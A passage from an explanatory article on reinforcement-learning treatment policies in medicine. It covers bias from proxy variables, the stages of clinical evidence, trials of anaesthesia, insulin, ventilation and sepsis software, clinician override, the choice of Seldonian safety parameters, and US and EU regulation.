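A policy can be racially biased even if race is not one of its inputs. The cost-prediction software excluded race and still underestimated Black patients' needs. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, point out that other variables often reflect the same history, so designers must either discard nearly all their data to remove every trace of it or keep biased data.

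A policy may also harm patients if it lacks information about a relevant difference between them. Suppose a drug raises survival by 6 percentage points in women and lowers it by 4 in men, with equal numbers of each. A policy that ignores sex gives the drug to everyone, because the average effect is a gain of 1 point. If the policy takes sex into account, it gives the drug only to women, which raises the average gain to 3 points and harms no men.

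The case against using race is stronger than the case against using sex, because race is a social category and a poor guide to an individual's biology. *From Algorithm to Bedside* says that race corrections in formulas for kidney function, lung function and obstetric risk have often systematically disadvantaged Black patients. According to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 that race and ethnicity should no longer be used to interpret lung tests. A policy that takes race as an input can also learn to copy clinicians' unequal treatment directly. Learning separately for each group leaves fewer records for each decision, as in the example of cautious under-treatment.

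Separating the data used to check a policy from the data used to choose a treatment resolves much of the disagreement. Obermeyer and colleagues needed to know patients' race to find the fault in the cost predictions. The correction changed which outcome the algorithm predicted and still left race out of the inputs. A Seldonian algorithm can likewise use group labels in its safety test and return a policy that does not take them as inputs.

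Some errors can't be fixed by changing the reward. If pulse oximeters read too high in many Black patients, a policy with no other information will give some of them oxygen too late, because it can't tell which patients have false readings. Adding race as an input would correct the average error but overcorrect for some patients and undercorrect for others, because skin colour varies widely within any racial group. A blood test that measures oxygen directly avoids the problem, and so would an oximeter that works equally well on all skin colours.

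## Evidence from patients, clinicians' use and regulation

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators and old records. Zhao sorts the evidence for a healthcare policy into six stages and finds that most published work on treatment stops in the early ones:

| Stage | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the model match the clinical decision? | Reasons for the chosen states, actions and rewards, which patients and staff have reviewed |
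| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checks for coverage, confounding, missing data and timing errors |
| Estimation | Does the policy seem to improve outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates, with their uncertainty |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Tests on subgroups, other rewards and bad cases |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help when staff use it? | Silent trials, randomised trials, gradual introduction |
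| Monitoring | Does the benefit last? | Continued checks on outcomes, overrides and data quality |

A Seldonian safety test is part of the estimation stage, so any fault in the formulation or the records also affects the test. In a silent trial, the software runs on live data but staff don't see its advice. Such a trial can reveal late laboratory results or missing measurements, but it can't show whether patients do better.

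Zhao wants each study to name the highest stage it has reached, so that nobody mistakes a simulation for clinical validation. The evidence needed also depends on the action. A clinic can test text messages on people early because it can easily stop sending them, but it needs more evidence before testing a drug dose. It is harder to decide how much evidence rationing needs, because refusing one person a call may do little harm, but refusing the same group for years may do a lot.

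### An anaesthetic controller tested on volunteers

In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, Moore, Panousis and colleagues (2010) connected a learned policy to a pump that gave healthy volunteers propofol, a fast-acting sedative. A monitor converted each volunteer's brain activity into a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores for deeper unconsciousness. Every five seconds, the policy used the score to choose an infusion rate. Its reward was the negative of the distance between the score and a target.

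The algorithm was trained on a simulated 21-year-old man, which took 50 million episodes and about a week of computing. The simulator varied how quickly the drug reached his brain. The researchers then tested the policy on a more varied group of 1,000 simulated patients.

Fifteen volunteers took part in the final test. The policy held each of them at targets of 40 and 60 for about half an hour each, and halfway through each period the researchers stimulated the volunteer's thigh electrically to imitate the disturbance of surgery. They had taken their goals from earlier studies of automated anaesthesia:

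| Measure | Goal | Target 40 | Target 60 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error | At most 7.5% | 7.4% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| Wobble around the volunteer's usual error | At most 5% | 6.2% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| Readings near the target | At least 80% | 75.6% | 90.5% | 82.9% |

The policy met all the goals on average but missed two of the three at the deeper target. That matters because high doses of propofol can depress breathing and blood pressure, and the policy could not remove the drug once the pump had delivered it. The scores also exclude the periods when the policy first sedated the volunteers or moved them to a new target, when it could most easily overshoot.

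The volunteers were fit, had an average age of 21 and were not having an operation. The study had no comparison group in which an anaesthetist controlled the anaesthesia. In a later report, also called *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014) say the findings need more rigorous clinical study. Anaesthesia is also an unusually favourable case because propofol has its peak effect in less than three minutes, so the policy can soon correct a mistake. The AI Clinician's reward for sepsis treatment, by contrast, depended on survival after 90 days.

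### Insulin doses for sixteen patients

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a system called RL-DITR on the records of 12,981 inpatients in Shanghai, then brought its policy to patients in several steps. One part of the system predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to insulin. The other searches for doses with good predicted results, but it also learns to imitate clinicians, which keeps the doses within a range familiar to them.

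The researchers first compared the system with 15 physicians on 40 past cases. Its doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. This comparison is a useful check that the doses are plausible, but an expert panel can be wrong about what would have happened to a patient's glucose.

In the trial that followed, 16 inpatients had five days of treatment guided by the system:

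| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose, mmol/L | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 10.0 mmol/L | 37.5% | 13.6% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The patients' glucose improved a great deal, and they spent no more time in the low range. But the trial had no control group, and these patients had entered hospital specifically to improve their glucose control. Many would probably have improved anyway with hospital meals and daily attention to their insulin.

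No patient had a severe low, but with only 16 patients, this result would occur about one time in twenty even if each patient's risk were 17%. Ruling out a risk above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 patients without a severe low.

Wang and colleagues think a large randomised trial would help establish the system's benefits. If patients' average glucose varied as much as it did on the last day, about 90 patients per group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 1 mmol/L. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% in the share of patients with severely low glucose would take about 2,300 per group. A trial can therefore be large enough to demonstrate a benefit but too small to tell us much about the harm that a safety constraint is supposed to limit.

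### Randomising small decisions

Phone apps can collect randomised evidence much faster. In a *micro-randomised trial*, software randomises each person again at every decision, such as whether to suggest a walk. Zhao credits research on HeartSteps, which encourages physical activity, with helping to establish the design.

Fifty people who each faced five decisions a day for six weeks would supply 10,500 randomised choices. As in the simulated insulin study, the probability of each choice is known, so clinicians' unrecorded impressions can't confound the results. But these choices provide less information than one choice from each of 10,500 patients would, because one person's responses tend to be similar.

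These trials usually measure a quick response, such as activity soon after a message. Zhao points out that better short-term behaviour may not lead to better long-term health. Repeated messages can also become a burden, and people who stop responding may have given up on the app. If an algorithm ignores their missing responses, it may learn to send more of the messages that made them quit.

### Ventilation advice that nobody had to follow

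Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, learned a ventilator policy, VentAI, from records and estimated its return at 83.3, compared with 51.1 for physicians. They used four-hour time steps, which can reverse the order of events. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions*, let their policy choose six ventilator settings instead of the two or three in earlier studies. They worked closely with healthcare professionals, but clinical deployment remains a future aim.

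The results for VentPilot, a newer system, are easy to mistake for those of a trial. Lee and colleagues published them in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on October 1, 2026. Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on similar methods, describes the study in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026). VentPilot learned from 3,002 patients and from intensive care doctors' preferences. The researchers then used two other sets of records to compare patients by how closely their care had resembled VentPilot's advice. Patients whose care more closely matched the advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days at Seoul National University Hospital (283 patients) and 3.1 more at Mayo Clinic (1,011 patients).

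Ventilator-free days usually means the number of days, out of the first 28, on which a patient is alive and breathing without a ventilator. Five more of them would be a large benefit. But nobody had assigned any of these patients to VentPilot, and their doctors had not seen its advice. An invented example shows how such a difference can arise when the advice has no effect. Suppose easier cases average 22 ventilator-free days and harder cases average 10, whatever settings their doctors choose:

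| Care | Easier cases | Harder cases | Average ventilator-free days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembled the advice | 70% | 30% | 18.4 |
| Differed from the advice | 40% | 60% | 14.8 |

The 3.6-day difference may arise only because doctors and the software agree more often about easier patients, a possibility that Bihorac raises for VentPilot. Lee and colleagues weighted the patients to make the groups more comparable, but weighting can correct only for recorded differences.

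Fitted Q-evaluation also estimated better results for VentPilot than for the doctors, which adds some support. But it too relied on recorded care, so differences in severity that the records didn't capture could have biased both estimates. The benefit could still be real. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a retrospective study and call for clinical evaluation.

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) describes an international trial that randomised patients to automated or protocolized conventional ventilation, with ventilator-free days as the main outcome. The automated systems adjusted the ventilator continuously in response to physiological measurements, whereas VentPilot gives advice, so the trial doesn't show whether that advice works. A similar trial of VentPilot could test this.

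### Sepsis advice at the bedside

Researchers have also planned studies of sepsis treatment advice on live patient data. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of a trial registration, describes a study with 64 participants, including both doctors and patients with sepsis. The doctors evaluate the AI Clinician as it runs in real time. The study excludes patients who are not receiving full active care. Ren and Liao suspected that their sequence model had learned from records of such patients to reduce treatment as lactate rose. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists an observational study by Imperial College London with an estimated 15 participants.

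Studies of this size can show whether the software works with live data and whether doctors find its advice sensible, but they are too small to measure an effect on survival. Detecting a fall in mortality from 22.5% to 20% would take a randomised trial with about 4,200 patients in each group.

A narrower policy, such as OVISS, would be easier to test. It covers only when to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in adults with septic shock who already receive noradrenaline, and does not adjust the dose. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* reports that researchers screened almost 500,000 admissions and included 14,453 patients, 3,608 of them for training. A trial could randomise doctors' decisions to start the drug or wait, which is far simpler than comparing 25 combinations of doses in 750 states.

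### Learning in simulated consultations

An algorithm can safely learn by trial and error on simulated patients. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train a language model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, to conduct medical consultations. The model was trained on 57,000 invented cases, with up to 60 messages in each, and another copy of Gemini played the patient.

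Some simulated patients withhold an important fact unless the model asks the right question. In one case, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips and mentions only "a blood pressure pill". When the trained model asks for its name, she says she started lisinopril two weeks ago. The model tells her only that a provider will discuss the next steps, but it then files notes that correctly name lisinopril as the cause and recommend stopping it and referring her to emergency care.

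A third Gemini model grades each consultation from 0 to 3. The management plan accounts for a third of the grade and the diagnosis for two ninths. The reward is this grade minus penalties, and a critical safety failure subtracts between 1 and 3 points. Improving the management plan from the worst grade to the best adds 1 point, enough to cancel the smallest penalty for a critical failure. The training method therefore discourages safety failures without setting a limit on how often they occur.

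When patients were deliberately difficult, training raised diagnostic accuracy from 81% to 88% and reduced missed warning signs by 31%. Physicians who didn't know which model was which preferred the trained one in 85 of 97 cases. The trained model still rated 4% to 5% of cases as less urgent than they were, about the same as before training. In 200 simulated consultations based on real hospital records, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 60%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

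All these comparisons are between the trained model and the same model before training, so they don't show how the trained model compares with doctors. The model, the simulated patients and the automatic grader are also all versions of Gemini, so they may miss the same problems. The physicians' preferences are therefore better evidence, although the physicians also judged simulated consultations.

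The largest gap concerns treatment. The simulator does not model how a patient responds to the recommended drug or dose, so the grader compares the plan with reference information for the case. Full marks therefore do not show whether the plan would help the patient. Liévin and colleagues say the model still needs prospective testing with real patients.

A simulator makes it easy to add a safety test. With 10,000 new simulated consultations, Hoeffding's bound has a margin of 1.2 percentage points. If the model missed a warning sign in 3.7% of them, the test would certify that its miss rate is below 5%. However, the certificate would apply only to patients like the simulated ones.

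### What happens when clinicians can refuse the advice

Physicians adopted 90.2% of RL-DITR's recommendations in the insulin trial and replaced the rest. The patients therefore received treatment from a combination of physicians and software, which Zhao calls a joint human–AI policy:

probability of a treatment = sum over possible recommendations of (probability of the recommendation × probability that the clinician then gives the treatment)

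A guarantee for the software alone covers only the recommendations. Suppose clinicians cause a severe harm in 20 of every 1,000 decisions, while the software would cause 15 if they always followed it. The software is better in routine cases but worse in difficult ones. When clinicians reject its advice, they do as well as they would have done without it:

| Who decides | Advice followed | Harms in 900 routine cases | Harms in 100 difficult cases | Total |
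|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | – | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Software alone | 100% | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Clinicians who reject all advice in difficult cases | 90% | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Clinicians who reject a ninth of the advice in routine cases | 90% | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Clinicians who reject two thirds of the advice in routine cases | 40% | 15 | 6 | 21 |

Software that passes a safety test could still make care worse. In the last row, clinicians trust their own judgment in routine cases, where the software is better, and rely on the software in cases they are unsure about, where it is worse. In the third row, clinicians and software together do better than either alone, so letting clinicians override the software can be valuable. The acceptance rate is a poor predictor of whether care improves, since the same 90% rate leads to 11 harms in one row and 16 in another.

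Before the insulin trial, Wang and colleagues asked endocrinologists to review the system's recommendations twice at the bedside, at least two weeks apart. Adoption rose to 77.5% at the second review, which Wang and colleagues interpret as growing trust. The rise could also reflect *automation bias*, a tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily. In the experiment described earlier with 228 critical care physicians, advice changed their decisions but did not significantly improve them.

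Too many alerts can lead clinicians to ignore good advice. Zhao recommends recording how the software presents its advice, how quickly clinicians respond and what they do when they override that advice. An explanation may help clinicians review a recommendation, but it can sound plausible without reflecting how the software produced the recommendation.

Testing the joint policy directly would avoid many of these problems. A hospital could toss a coin to decide whether clinicians see the advice, then compare the outcomes. The analyst wouldn't need to know how clinicians choose doses, because the only randomised action is showing the advice. If showing it reduced harm from 20 to 15 per 1,000 decisions, a t-test would typically need about 7,400 independent decisions to confirm a reduction, while Hoeffding's bound would need about 960,000.

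Even in this test, clinicians who see the advice for some patients may remember it when they treat others, which would make its effect harder to measure. Randomising whole wards reduces that problem but leaves far fewer units to compare. The advice also changes the records used to train later versions. If clinicians follow it 90% of the time, the new records will contain few examples of other decisions.

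### Who should choose g and δ?

Zhao asks researchers to document who chose a policy's objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules allow no exceptions. Hospitals should also ask who chose g, the measure of harm, and δ, the accepted probability that the algorithm returns a harmful policy. Different people may be best placed to choose each.

Patients have the strongest claim to decide what counts as harm. Someone on insulin who lives alone may accept higher glucose to avoid a severe low at night, and a policy tailored to that person could reflect this preference. Patients with septic shock usually can't take part in that decision, so a hospital could consult former patients and families in advance. Clinicians can add harms that patients would not know about. Developers know which harms can be measured from the records, but they have a commercial reason to prefer constraints on harms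 that are easy to limit.

A regulator is better placed than a single hospital to choose δ, because a hospital sees only its own result, while a regulator can consider the total number of harmful approvals across all hospitals. A regulator could also set a fixed ceiling on harm, so that hospitals with worse care don't get looser limits.

A very small δ also delays the adoption of good candidates. In the earlier example, where the candidate reduced harm by 0.08 per patient, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raised the number of records needed from 937 to about 1,440. If the candidate really is that good and each new record comes from a patient under present care, the delay results in about 40 harms that the candidate would have prevented. If the candidate is instead harmful by the same amount and would remain in use for 10,000 patients, the smaller δ prevents at most 32 harms on average. If monitoring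 would stop the policy after 1,000 patients, that figure falls to about three. The right δ therefore depends on how often candidates are harmful and how quickly the hospital would notice.

### Is it fair to randomise patients?

Better evidence often requires assigning some treatments at random, and a doctor can object that each patient should get whatever seems best for them. This objection is strong when the doctor has good reason to prefer one treatment, and a trial should then leave that patient out. It is weaker when clinicians disagree, because the treatment already depends partly on which doctor is on duty. The hospital learns little from this variation because it doesn't know how likely each patient was to get each treatment.

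Randomisation should also stay within the range that clinicians consider acceptable. The settings in Thomas and colleagues' simulated insulin study went outside it. A narrower range would be safer, but the algorithm would learn less about settings beyond that range.

Consent is also a problem because patients with sepsis may be too ill to decide about a trial, so researchers may have to ask a relative or get approval for another consent procedure. The patients in Wang and colleagues' trial gave written consent, while an ethics committee waived it for the old records. The AI Clinician study excludes patients who have opted out of research use of their data.

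Continuing current practice after an NSF result is also a choice that affects patients. It is reasonable to demand more evidence for a new policy than for a familiar one, because clinicians know the familiar treatment's dangers and how to manage them. But if patients are already suffering avoidable harm, there is reason to collect the missing evidence. A hospital that neither changes its practice nor studies the alternatives may let that harm continue indefinitely.

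### Regulation

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. A policy that controls a pump directly can't meet that condition, and one that recommends a dose without understandable reasons may not either. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration explains how it interprets the exclusion.

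The agency's 2024 guidance on planned changes applies to AI software that is a medical device. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing future updates and the tests each must pass. Once the agency has authorised the plan, updates that follow it don't need a new application. The plan could include a Seldonian safety test, but the guidance doesn't require one.

A US anti-discrimination rule issued in 2024 requires health organisations that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The cost-prediction software that underestimated Black patients' needs did not use race, so a search for such inputs would have missed it. The rule's general ban on discrimination could still apply to the software.

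The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a probabilistic limit, although the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Act requires developers to test those systems against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that are set in advance and suit the system's purpose. It does not specify a value for δ or require a high-confidence bound on harm. A developer could therefore set a threshold for the average error rate without calculating how likely a harmful policy is to pass the test.
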